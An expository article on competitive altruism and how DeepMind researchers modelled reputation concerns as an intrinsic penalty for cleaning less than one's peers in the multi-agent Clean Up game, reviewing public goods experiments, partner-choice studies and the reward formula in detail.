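# Competitive altruism as an intrinsic reward: aversion to a lower reputation than one's peers in cooperative multi-agent games

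## Public goods, rewards and the Clean Up game

Competitive altruism is the hypothesis that people compete to appear more generous than those around them, because others prefer the most generous as partners. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have built a version of this idea into a computer model of cooperation. In the model, small groups of learning programs play a video game called Clean Up, in which players can keep eating only if someone cleans a river. In addition to game points, each program receives an internal penalty, which is largest when it has cleaned less than its group's average. The researchers interpret this penalty as an aversion to having a lower reputation than one's peers. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) presented the model and compared it with 120 human players.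 *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the same data and formula, and explicitly linked the penalty to competitive altruism.

### The linear public goods game

A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. An irrigation channel that a village maintains together is an example: the water also reaches the farmer who stayed at home on the day of the digging. Economists study the problem in the laboratory with a very simple game. Each of n players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many of them, c, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor M and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. A player's payoff is

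u = e − c + (M/n) × (sum of all contributions)

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used what has become the standard version, with four players, 20 tokens each and M = 1.6. Each token put in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, of which each player gets 0.4, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. The table gives a player's payoff when the other three contribute everything and when they contribute nothing.

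| Others who contribute all 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them. Keeping them is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a player who cares only about money, whatever the others do. Yet if all four players keep their tokens, each ends with 20, whereas each would have had 32 if all had contributed fully. Universal free riding gives the group its smallest possible total. This conflict between individual and group interest exists only when M is between 1 and n. If M is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total, and if M is above n, a contributor gets back more than one token for each token contributed.

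In laboratory experiments, contributions fall towards the selfish prediction without quite reaching it. Fehr and Gächter found that in the last of ten rounds, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing and the rest gave little. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment. In groups that kept the same members, 82.5 percent of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round. The punishers gained nothing material, and wiping out another player's earnings for a round cost them 30 tokens.

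Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to exclude reputation. Players never learned who the others were. In groups with fixed members, the computer also shuffled the order in which it listed the other players' contributions, so that nobody could track a free rider from one round to the next. The DeepMind experiment allows players to form reputations.

### How agents learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a strategy by trial and error, without a programmer specifying it. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that determines its actions from its observations. In the DeepMind model, the policy is a neural network whose input is mostly pixels showing the area around the agent. The agent's actions are close to random at first. When a series of actions brings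 more reward than the agent's estimate, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make those actions more likely in similar situations. When the reward is lower than the estimate, the algorithm makes them less likely.

The algorithm optimizes the sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. McKee and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, so a reward about 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one.

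Learning is harder when several agents learn in the same world. Each agent in the DeepMind model has its own network and learns only from its own experience. The other four agents are part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. Staying in the orchard brings a high reward as long as another agent cleans the river, but a low one once the others have also learned to stay. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) identify two obstacles in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The agents have to arrive at a cooperative pattern as a group, and each has to connect a selfish act that is rewarded now with a loss that comes much later. Researchers call the second problem temporal credit assignment.

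Hughes and colleagues noted in 2025 that many studies have found that agents rewarded only for their own score usually do not learn to cooperate in social dilemmas. Giving every agent the group's total score as its reward does not easily solve the problem, because some agents then learn to do very little while still receiving the shared reward. A common remedy is to add a term to each agent's reward without changing the game.

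### Two vocabularies of motive

In reinforcement learning, the reward from the game is called extrinsic, a reward term added inside the agent is called intrinsic, and the agent learns from their sum. The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it describes doing something for its own sake, and its first uses in reinforcement learning stayed close to that meaning. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. When the agent predicted a change in light or sound poorly, it received intrinsic reward in proportion to the error. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to something else, which resembles curiosity.

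The meaning of "intrinsic motivation" has since widened a good deal. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field normally applies it to any interpretable term added to a reward function. Adding such a term is mathematically the same as "shaping", or steering a learner with extra rewards, but the added term is interpreted as a mechanism inside the agent.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn against confusing intrinsic with internal motivation. A child who does homework to avoid a parent's sanction has an external and extrinsic motive. One who does it because good marks may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. Only the child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated. By this test, a penalty for cleaning less than one's peers is internal but hardly intrinsic, since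 it doesn't depend on any interest in cleaning. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, see a continuum of reward signals with no firm line between intrinsic and extrinsic. On either view, calling a reward intrinsic is no evidence that an agent, or the person it models, values contributing for its own sake.

Economists draw the lines elsewhere. In 2006 Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, described a good deed as the product of three motives that an observer cannot see separately. A person who contributes an amount a obtains

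(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·[γ_a·E(v_a) − γ_y·E(v_y)]

Here v_a is the intrinsic motive, how much the person values contributing for its own sake. The extrinsic motive is v_y·y, the person's taste for money times the payment per unit contributed. C(a) is the cost of the effort. The part in square brackets is the reputational motive, which economists also call image motivation. E(v_a) and E(v_y) are observers' best guesses, after seeing the contribution and the payment, of how public-spirited and how greedy the person is. The weights γ_a and γ_y are how much the person cares about being thought public-spirited and about not being thought greedy. The factor x measures how visible the contribution is. When nobody can see it, x is zero and the reputational motive disappears, while the intrinsic and extrinsic motives stay the same.

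In this model, payment can weaken the signal a donation sends, because observers wonder whether the donor gave for the money. Bénabou and Tirole also leave open whether people value a good reputation because it makes them more attractive partners or simply because it is pleasant to have.

Economists and computer scientists would both call an apple in Clean Up an extrinsic reward. A computer scientist would call the penalty for a poor cleaning record intrinsic, while to an economist it looks like an image motive. It differs from the image motive in Bénabou and Tirole's model, where observers form beliefs about a person's character. DeepMind's model calculates the penalty directly from the cleaning records, so no other agent has to hold an opinion.

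### The rules of Clean Up

Clean Up is a public goods game in which five players move around a grid of 23 by 16 squares, with an orchard and, some distance away, a river. Each apple a player collects earns one point, which was worth half a penny to the human participants. Pollution builds up in the river at random but at a steady average rate, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow back. This regrowth rate is the public good. Players can remove pollution with a water beam, but they must leave the orchard to use it, so nobody can clean and collect apples at once. A player's contribution is the time they spend cleaning, measured in time steps.

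Apple growth slows linearly as river pollution rises between two thresholds. In the human version, apples grow at full speed while pollution fills less than 30 percent of the river, at half speed at 45 percent, and not at all above 60 percent. In the agents' version, any pollution slows growth, which stops at 32 percent. McKee and colleagues changed the settings because people and agents react at different speeds, and this is one reason to be careful when comparing their raw scores.

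Agents trained in episodes that began with a river saturated with pollution and an empty orchard, so nobody could earn a point until someone had cleaned. Human episodes and the agents' final test began with a clean river and a full orchard. Human episodes lasted 2,000 steps, or about two minutes, while agent episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

Players also have a "ticketing" tool, a form of the costly punishment that Fehr and Gächter studied. In the human game, a player who gives a ticket loses 4 points and the player who receives it loses 40. For the agents, the figures are 1 and 50. Hughes and colleagues explained in 2025 that they kept the tool for consistency with earlier work. They did not vary it because they wanted to study a reputation mechanism that does not need sanctions.

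Clean Up is more demanding than the token game. Players need some skill to clean efficiently, must walk back to the orchard to benefit from the cleaning, and have to settle who goes to the river and when. They also have a limited view of the map, part of which was out of a participant's sight during 94.3 percent of steps.

### How much of a dilemma it is

In the linear game, the payoff formula guarantees a conflict between individual and group interests. Clean Up has no such formula, so McKee and colleagues looked for the conflict in the human data. They measured payoffs in apples and left tickets out, because punishment would lower free riders' scores and hide the temptation to free ride.

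Within a group, each step that a participant cleaned above the group average was associated with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the group's average apple count. Between groups, each extra step in a group's average cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per member. The linear game has the same reversal in sign, so Clean Up passes this test.

Combining the two slopes gives a rough estimate of the size of the conflict. One more step of cleaning by one of five members raises the group average by a fifth of a step, which is associated with about 0.74 more apples for each member. It also moves the cleaner four-fifths of a step up relative to the average, which is associated with about 0.78 fewer apples for the cleaner. The net effect on the cleaner is close to zero, whereas a contributor in the linear game loses a net 0.6 on every token. The estimate is only rough because these are correlations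 across people who chose how much to clean. It suggests that cleaning in Clean Up leaves a player well behind the others in the group but, on average, reduces the player's own total rather little.

An average can hide a temptation to defect that depends on what the others do. McKee and colleagues looked for one by sorting participants into cooperators, who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode, and defectors, who cleaned for fewer. They chose the cut-off using a statistical method that finds natural breaks in a distribution. The average numbers of apples are shown below beside the matching payoffs from the linear game.

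| | Clean Up: cooperate | Clean Up: defect | Linear game: contribute 20 | Linear game: contribute 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others cooperate | 372.2 | 465.5 | 32 | 44 |
| All others defect | 150.0 | 109.6 | 8 | 20 |

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues set out the conditions that such payoffs must meet in a social dilemma. A player must receive more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player is the only cooperator. Both conditions hold here, since 372.2 is far above 109.6 and 150.0. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, where a defector among cooperators receives more than by cooperating, or fear, where defecting is better than being exploited when few others cooperate.

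The linear game has both greed and fear, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Clean Up has only greed, like Chicken, where each player would like the other to give way but giving way alone is better than a collision. In Clean Up, a lone defector collects about 93 more apples than a member of a fully cooperating group, but a lone cooperator collects about 40 more than a member of a group in which everybody defects. The lone cleaner does the work for five players but is still better off because it collects some of the extra apples.

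Free riding is not a dominant strategy in Clean Up, because even a purely selfish player has reason to clean when nobody else will. The players' interests conflict over who does the cleaning. Concern for reputation has a narrower role here than in the token game, since it only has to raise cleaning above the level that self-interest already supports.

A participant who cleaned for 75 steps still counts as a "defector", so a group of five defectors could have cleaned for up to 375 steps in total. The figure of 109.6 apples describes groups that cleaned too little, and it might well have been lower if nobody had cleaned the river at all.

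Hughes and colleagues (2018) used a different procedure to study artificial agents. They created defectors by disabling some agents' ability to clean, and encouraged the rest to cooperate by giving them a small share in the group's reward. The payoffs again showed greed. Ordinary selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in the game. The orchard starts empty, no apples grow until an agent happens to clean, and the other four agents are then free to eat whatever grows.

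## Competitive altruism: the hypothesis and its experimental tests

A player who cleans the river in Clean Up gives up reward for a benefit that goes mostly to the other four players. Evolutionary biologists have two older explanations for such sacrifices. Helpers may share genes with the people they help, or they may expect the same people to return the favour. Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, argued that neither easily explains why people give to charity or risk their lives for strangers. Under competitive altruism, helpers benefit because generous people attract better partners. The biologist Gilbert Roberts introduced the term in 1998 as a counterpart to "reciprocal altruism".

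### Why it could pay to give more than a rival

*The benefits of being seen to help others* (Roberts, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) sets out the assumptions behind the theory. People differ in their value as partners, because some have more to offer or are more willing to share it. Observers learn about these differences from helpful acts and can then choose whom to deal with. If these assumptions hold, a person who gives something away now may later make up the loss through a beneficial partnership.

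The competition arises because choosers compare candidates. Suppose two people want a partnership worth 10 points to each of them, and the chooser will pick whoever has given more. If one gives 3 points, the other can win the partnership by giving 4, for a net gain of 6. The first person then has a reason to give 5. The bidding can continue until each is giving about as much as the partnership is worth. If a lottery assigned partners instead, a giver would get nothing in return.

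A good partner has to be both able and willing to help, and one person may not be both. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, asked people to choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. When two partners were equally fair, choosers usually preferred the richer one. When one was rich and stingy and the other poor and fair, they put fairness first, especially if the partners' wealth was liable to change. Choosers therefore value generosity even in a partner with little to give.

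### Signals and markets

Observers also need a reason to believe that a generous act reveals anything about the giver. The usual reason comes from costly signalling theory, which grew out of Amotz Zahavi's work on animals in the 1970s. A peacock's tail is hard to grow and makes it harder to escape predators, so only a healthy bird can grow a large one and survive. Hardy and Van Vugt apply the same reasoning to money. Someone who earns £100 can give away £50 and still have £50, but someone who earns £40 cannot give that much.

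A signal separates two types of people when it costs less than one type gains from sending it and more than the other type gains. The gains can differ because of intentions as well as wealth. A person who means to cooperate for years may gain a great deal from being chosen as a partner, while a cheat gains only until the partner notices and leaves. A gift is therefore an honest signal of intent if it costs more than the cheat would gain but less than the cooperator would.

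Roberts and colleagues avoid the term "costly signalling" because high cost does not by itself make the signal honest. They attribute honesty to the difference in what the two types stand to gain. A critical review, *The Handicap Principle*, rejects Zahavi's claim to have found a general principle behind all honest communication. That criticism does not rule out competitive altruism, which requires only that generosity predict future behaviour reasonably well. Signalling theory also does not explain why people would signal by helping rather than by burning money or wasting time.

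Another line of argument compares partner choice to a market. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed biological market theory in the 1990s to explain trade between animals that can switch partners. Female baboons, for example, groom mothers in exchange for access to their infants, and lower-ranking females have to groom for longer. Grooming benefits the mother directly and need not reveal anything about the groomer. In competitive altruism, the gift may go to someone else, and the person choosing a partner treats it as information about the giver. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) describes a contest in which people want to be known as the "best Samaritan" on the block rather than just a good one.

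However, partner choice does not have to produce a race to be the most generous. *Free to choose* describes an account by Baumard, André and Sperber in which people leave partners who take too much, which favours dividing benefits in proportion and so leads people towards fairness. Roberts and colleagues also point out that a very conspicuous gift may lead observers to suspect that the giver wants a reward, and that some people hide their good deeds or hold back from helping in public.

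### Other explanations for the same generosity

Several other theories also predict that people will give at a cost to themselves. The table sets out where they differ.

| Explanation | What the giver gets | Must others see the gift? | Does it need partner choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive altruism | A better partner | Yes | Yes |
| Direct reciprocity | Help from the recipient | Only the recipient | No |
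| Indirect reciprocity | Help from an observer | Yes | No |
| Conformity | The comfort of doing as others do | No | No |
| Pleasure in giving | The pleasure itself | No | No |

Researchers have most often confused competitive altruism with indirect reciprocity, in which an observer gives something up to reward someone who has helped a third person. Under competitive altruism, someone who chooses a helper as a partner need not sacrifice anything for them. For example, an employer who hires a dedicated volunteer isn't repaying the volunteer's good deeds, and both may benefit from the job. Roberts and colleagues add that indirect reciprocity works only if people withhold help from those who don't help others, and that it gives no reason for gifts to escalate.

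Partner choice and indirect reciprocity can work together. In image scoring, a model of indirect reciprocity, a person's score rises after helping and falls after refusing to help. Refusing to help a defector therefore damages the refuser's score, while helping defectors undermines cooperation. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) changed the model so that individuals could choose whom in their group to help. Random pairing had produced cycles of cooperation and defection, but with partner choice, cooperation was almost complete.

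Conformity would lead people to move their contributions toward the group's average, from above or below, whether or not anyone was about to choose a partner. People who enjoy giving, the intrinsic motive in Bénabou and Tirole's model, should give even when nobody can find out. Being watched can raise giving for many reasons, so the most informative experiments on competitive altruism compare people whose gifts are only visible with people whose visible gifts can also get them chosen as partners.

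### Whether generous people are preferred

The first experiments mainly tested whether generosity improves a person's standing. Pat Barclay published one in 2004, which is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Reputational Benefits of Altruism and Altruistic Punishment* (Barclay, 2005). Groups of four played a public goods game and then a trust game, in which they could entrust money to one another. Contributions fell over the rounds of the public goods game when players had no opportunity to gain a reputation, and rose when they did. Contributions were less likely to drop in the final round when players had to compete for the most generous reputation than when they could gain a reputation without competing.

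In the ordinary reputation condition, players entrusted more money to the highest contributor than to either of the two lowest. In the competitive condition, they entrusted less to the lowest contributor than to any of the other three, which looks more like a penalty for coming last than a prize for coming first.

In one of three studies by Hardy and Van Vugt, 66 students in groups of three decided how much of 100 pence to put into a fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Half the groups then saw what each member had given. Those groups chose the highest contributor as leader 82 percent of the time. The other groups did so 36 percent of the time, close to the one in three expected by chance. In the short run, the highest contributors earned less than the others, an average of 146 pence compared with 166.

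In another study, 50 groups of three took money from a shared pot of 500 pence, and received nothing if they took more than the pot held in total. Members then rated one another from 1 to 7 as partners for a later task. The member who had taken the least scored 5.8 on average, the middle one 4.9 and the one who had taken the most 3.2. Hardy and Van Vugt did not measure whether the generous members would have recovered their losses in later games, so they did not test the last step of the argument, that generosity benefits the giver overall.

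Their final study tested the reverse effect, whether status makes people generous. Participants randomly assigned as group leaders contributed in 81 percent of rounds, compared with 65 percent for ordinary members. But in a similar experiment reported in Barclay's thesis, giving people high status through their ranking in a quiz had no detectable effect on their contributions. The evidence that generosity earns status is therefore stronger than the evidence that status makes people generous.

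### Adding partner choice

Hardy and Van Vugt varied whether contributions were visible, but not whether they affected anyone's chance of being chosen. *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007) separated the two. Adults in pairs could each donate up to ten dollars, which the experimenters doubled. A third person then joined one of them for another game. In two conditions chance decided which one, and the newcomer knew the donations in only one of these conditions. In the third condition the newcomer knew the donations and chose a partner. People donated more when the newcomer could choose, according to *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024). That paper also describes a similar experiment with children, in which eight-year-olds shared more when somebody might choose them for a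 later game, but five-year-olds did not.

Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts found a similar result in 2010 with a two-stage game. Participants contributed more when their contributions were public, and more still when they knew that others might choose partners for the second stage. Those who contributed more also formed more profitable partnerships. In a 2013 experiment, the same researchers found that partner choice was more effective than indirect reciprocity at getting people to invest in a reputation. Roberts and colleagues hold that evidence for the theory must show that people give more in front of potential partners, that choosers prefer those who give more, and that generous people end up with higher net payoffs. The 2010 experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

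Barclay and Raihani, who co-wrote that review, also worked on a larger experiment that did not find the extra effect of partner choice. For *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) recruited 2,253 people online. One participant either split 50 cents equally with a passive receiver or kept 45 cents. A third party, who also had 50 cents, could spend up to 45 cents responding to an unfair division. Depending on the condition, each cent spent either punished the unfair person by removing one cent or helped the receiver by adding one.

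One of two third parties then played a trust game with a bystander. The bystander could send up to 30 cents, which the experimenters tripled, and the third party decided how much to return. Either chance or the bystander selected the third party, as in Barclay and Willer's design. The experiment tested helping as directly as punishment, although only punishers appear in the title.

Third parties spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would know what they had done than when nobody would, and about 8 cents more when the bystander could also choose between them. The 3-cent difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), either for punishing or for helping. The difference was in the predicted direction, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect, but it does not clearly support escalation.

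Although the third parties hardly competed to be chosen, bystanders behaved as the theory predicts. When two helpers had spent different amounts, bystanders chose the more generous one in 63 of 65 cases. When two punishers had spent different amounts, bystanders chose the bigger spender in 36 of 56 cases. Third parties who had spent more also returned more of the money entrusted to them, so their generosity was an honest signal.

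Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the reward for being chosen may explain this. In the earlier experiments the chosen person received new money to play with, whereas here a bystander could choose someone and then send nothing. Being chosen still paid on average. Bystanders sent about 18 cents, which tripled to 54, and third parties kept roughly two-thirds of that, or about 36 cents. This was more than twice the 16 cents that the average helper had spent. But participants could not know this in advance, and about a third of the third parties failed at least one question about the incentives. Excluding them did not change the main findings. Partner choice may raise giving mainly when people are sure that being chosen will pay.

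### The Giardini experiment and its citation

To support their use of competitive altruism, Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment by Francesca Giardini and others as showing that the hypothesis explains behaviour in simple public goods games better than other models do. However, *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of an experiment, both with partner choice, and did not compare the hypothesis with rival models.

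The experiment involved 160 students at the University of Valencia, in ten sessions of 16. Each student played ten rounds of a public goods game in a group of four, with 50 points a round and a multiplier of 1.5. For five minutes they could then send ready-made messages, true or false, about who "cooperates" and who "does not cooperate". They repeated both stages in new groups. Finally, two randomly selected leaders took turns picking members until each had a group of eight, and the new groups played one more round with a multiplier of 3. The students knew about all the stages from the start.

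In the competitive treatment, only the final group that contributed more was paid for the last round, while in the other treatment both groups were paid. Leaders picked everyone in both treatments, so nobody risked being left out, and neither treatment assigned the final groups at random. The comparison can therefore measure the effect of adding competition between groups to partner choice, but not the effect of partner choice itself.

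Students in the competitive treatment contributed more (p = 0.031 and p = 0.003 in the two ten-round games), and the gap grew as the selection approached. Their contributions did not show the usual fall at the end. In the last round, all ten competitive groups contributed more than any of the ten non-competitive groups, but they had a financial reason to do so, since the group that contributed less went unpaid.

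The earlier rounds are better evidence, because both treatments paid the same for them. The students had reason to build a good reputation if they wanted to join a winning group. But the statistical tests for those rounds treated each student's average as a separate observation, although members of a group had been reacting to one another for ten rounds. This probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

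Giardini and colleagues came closest to comparing theories when they tested two predictions about gossip, both derived from competitive altruism. Cooperative people might mostly tell the truth, to keep reputations reliable, or they might spread lies about rivals. In the competitive treatment, higher contributors sent a larger share of truthful messages. The experiment is consistent with competitive altruism, but it does not show that competitive altruism explains the contributions better than conformity, indirect reciprocity or a simple wish to earn money in the final round.

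### Competition among chimpanzees

Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues looked for the same competition in chimpanzees, using the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers to divide a reward, here eight grapes, with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the competitive version, two proposers made offers and the responder could accept only one. The control version had a single proposer.

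The researchers had predicted that competition would raise the total offered, but it did not. By the ninth session the average offer was about 3 grapes with one proposer and 2.5 with two. Within sessions, however, the estimated probability that a chimpanzee offered more in the last trial than in the first was higher with a rival (0.57) than without one (0.37). This was partly because chimpanzees with a rival started lower, at 2.3 grapes on average compared with 3.5, and had more room to go up.

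A chimpanzee could produce such an increase without paying attention to its rival. After a rejection, chimpanzees raised their next offer about half the time, compared with 29 percent after an acceptance, but they did not tend to match the offer that had beaten them. Stronger evidence of competition comes from trials in which one proposer could see the other's offer before responding. By the final session, chimpanzees that had just lost were outbidding offers of up to four grapes more often than in a simulation where offers were independent.

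These animals were not building a reputation for generosity, because the responder received the grapes directly and no third party used the offers to choose a partner for a later game. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues acknowledge that the task could also be seen as economic bargaining. The results fit the market argument better than the signalling one, and they do little to explain why a person would clean a river for a whole group.

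### Newer work

More recent research has extended the theory instead of repeating the partner-choice experiments. The 2025 paper *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* models a drawback of partner choice that the original hypothesis leaves out. When partners are easy to replace, individuals have less stake in their current partner's welfare. In the model, they usually help more when others can see them and less when nobody can. If this is right, average cooperation could fall even as public generosity rises.

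Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Kill them with kindness*, asked 103 heterosexual women how far they agreed with statements about using kindness and generosity strategically. Women who agreed more also scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal advantage, and lower on agreeableness. Some of this overlap was built into the questionnaire, because many of its statements described manipulation. The answers also concern deliberate tactics, but competitive altruism does not require people to have a tactic in mind.

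### From evolutionary function to felt motive

Why a behaviour evolved and what a person feels when doing it are separate questions. Hunger helps keep animals alive, but a hungry animal wants food and need not have any idea of survival. The biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished these questions, and *Looking Like a Million Dollars*, a study of giving in experimental games, applies the distinction to altruism. Generosity may have spread because it benefited generous people, while they may act from sympathy, the pleasure of giving or respect for a norm. Hardy and Van Vugt likewise suggest the process may be automatic, and people may not know why they are being generous.

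The partner-choice experiments measured how much people gave. A participant who gives more when a newcomer is about to choose a partner may expect more income from the next game, enjoy admiration, want to win, or dread looking stingy beside the other candidate. Any of these motives would lead to a larger gift, and all are compatible with competitive altruism as an explanation of why giving more benefits the giver.

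A motive shaped by partner choice could still operate where no choice is available. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, tested 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan with a trust game that allowed punishment. Participants who thought that people around them could easily find new partners returned more money and punished less. Participants noticed a cue within the experiment about switching partners, but their behaviour followed their beliefs about everyday life. People might therefore bring a concern for reputation into Clean Up, even though its rules give players no way to choose their group. However, the evidence is correlational and does not identify the feeling involved.

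The DeepMind model assumes that people feel the aversion McKee and colleagues describe, a dislike of having a lower reputation than their peers. Hughes and colleagues posit a preference for a higher reputation than others in the group, and justify it either as an investment that may bring later benefits or as a signal of quality. Both justifications concern what a good reputation achieves. They do not settle whether people are driven by discomfort at ranking below their peers or a desire to rank above them, or whether they compare themselves with the group's average or with its most generous member. Evidence for the aversion itself would have to show that people dislike ranking below their peers even when nobody is choosing a partner and no later payment depends on their rank.

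## The reputation reward, term by term

McKee and colleagues turned this aversion into a number that a program can learn from. On every time step of Clean Up, an agent's total reward is

r = r_e + r_i

The extrinsic reward, r_e, is the agent's points from apples minus any it loses through tickets. The intrinsic reward, r_i, is the reputation reward, which compares the agent's contributions with those of its group:

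r_i = −α × max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β × max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here c_self is the agent's contribution record, a running measure of how much it has cleaned recently, and c̄ is the group's average record. The expression max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so at most one of the two terms is nonzero. An agent loses α, the falling-behind weight, for each unit its record is below the average, or β, the getting-ahead weight, for each unit it is above.

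The reputation reward is therefore at most zero, so apples are the only source of positive reward. The formula has the same structure as one economists use to model a dislike of unequal payoffs, which Hughes and colleagues gave to Clean Up agents in 2018. The reputation reward, however, compares agents' cleaning instead of their apples.

### The two weights

McKee and colleagues drew each agent's α at random from 2.4 to 3.0 and its β from 0.16 to 0.20, with all values in each range equally likely. At the middle values, 2.7 and 0.18, the penalty for falling behind is 15 times the penalty for getting ahead by the same distance. Across individual agents, the ratio can range from 12 to nearly 19. They varied the weights because people differ, and because mixed populations of learning agents can behave differently from uniform ones.

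They interpret the large weight as an aversion to having a lower reputation than one's peers, which could make a person less attractive as a partner. They interpret the small weight as an aversion to being exploited, since a person who is easy to exploit loses ground to others. Hughes and colleagues kept both interpretations in 2025 and added that the difference between the weights reflects a hypothesis from Pat Barclay's work, that helping more than others and helping less than others affect reputation in psychologically distinct ways.

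The formula doesn't require either interpretation. It uses only cleaning records, and a sense of duty or a wish to fit in could produce the same penalty for an agent below the average. The getting-ahead penalty is just as open to interpretation. An agent receives it when the other four rely on its cleaning and eat apples, but also when all five are working hard and it has cleaned for a little longer than the rest.

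### The contribution record

The record is a running total that fades. On each step, q is 1 if the agent cleaned and 0 if it did not, and the record becomes

c(t) = 0.97 × c(t−1) + q(t)

Every record starts each episode at zero. Past cleaning loses 3 percent of its weight on each step, so half is left after about 23 steps and about 5 percent after 100. An agent that starts from zero and cleans for ten steps in a row reaches a record of about 8.7. One that never stops cleaning approaches 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33.

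Both papers describe c_self as the amount of pollution an agent has cleaned, but the update counts only the steps on which the agent cleaned. An agent therefore gets the same credit for a shot that removes a lot of pollution as for a shot that removes a little.

The record fades very quickly for a measure of reputation. At the speed of the human game, 23 steps last less than a second and a half. An agent could clean without a break for the first half of an episode, move to the orchard, and 150 steps later have almost the same record as an agent that had never cleaned. The record is closer to a measure of current effort than to a reputation in the everyday sense.

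### A worked example

Suppose the five agents in a group have records of 10, 6, 4, 0 and 0, for an average of 4, and all have the middle weights. On the next step, only agent D cleans. The table shows the reputation reward before and after, assuming the group average includes the agent's own record.

| Agent | Record | Reputation reward | Next record | Next reputation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
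| A | 10 | −1.08 | 9.70 | −1.01 |
| B | 6 | −0.36 | 5.82 | −0.31 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 3.88 | −0.54 |
| D | 0 | −10.80 | 1.00 | −8.32 |
| E | 0 | −10.80 | 0 | −11.02 |

Agent A is 6 units above the average and loses 0.18 × 6 = 1.08 points. D and E are only 4 units below it but lose 2.7 × 4 = 10.8 points each, ten times as much.

If D had stayed idle, all the records would have faded together and D would have lost 10.48 points on the next step. Cleaning reduced that loss by 2.16. The reduction is less than the full weight of 2.7 because D's own record makes up a fifth of the average, so cleaning also raised the average against which D and everyone else are compared. C, which had been exactly at the average, now falls just below it and begins to lose points, and E's position gets worse although E did nothing new.

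### How the agents learn

On each step, an agent receives an image of the area around it and a list of five numbers giving its own contribution record and those of the other four agents. Hughes and colleagues call this list the social observation. The records are used in the reward formula and are also fed into the agent's neural network, so the agent can directly observe what it is losing points for. In the anonymous condition, the researchers degraded the information about the other agents.

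The network condenses the image with convolutional layers, combines the result with the five records, and passes everything to a long short-term memory, which retains information from earlier steps. The network then outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action, and an estimate of the discounted reward still to come.

The learning algorithm, called advantage actor-critic, uses the second output to judge the first:

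1. The agents play, and the program stores what each one observed, did and received.
2. For each step, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that followed, both apples and penalties.
3. It subtracts the network's own estimate from that total. The difference, called the advantage, makes the action more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.
4. It also adjusts the estimate towards the total that the agent actually received.

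An action can therefore become more likely even when every reward that follows it is negative, as long as the total loss is smaller than the network estimated. Suppose an agent is far behind its group and the network estimates its future reward at −40. The agent happens to go to the river and clean, and the total is −25. The advantage is +15, so cleaning becomes more likely.

The reputation reward also eases temporal credit assignment. When an agent cleans, its record rises on the same step, and its penalty shrinks if it was behind its peers. The extra apples grow later, in another part of the map, and other agents eat most of them.

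This matters most early in training, when the orchard starts empty but agents acting almost at random sometimes clean. If all the records are at zero and one agent cleans for a single step, it loses about 0.14 points on that step and the other four each lose 0.54. From then on, the other four lose less if they also clean.

McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition. They ran 2,000 copies of the game in parallel, and each copy drew five agents at random from the population for every episode. A separate process for each agent then used that agent's experience to update only its own network. A small bonus for unpredictable behaviour kept the policies from settling too early. Each agent learned from 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes. At the speed of the human game, that would take 69 days of continuous play, whereas the human participants played 14 episodes, or about 28 minutes.

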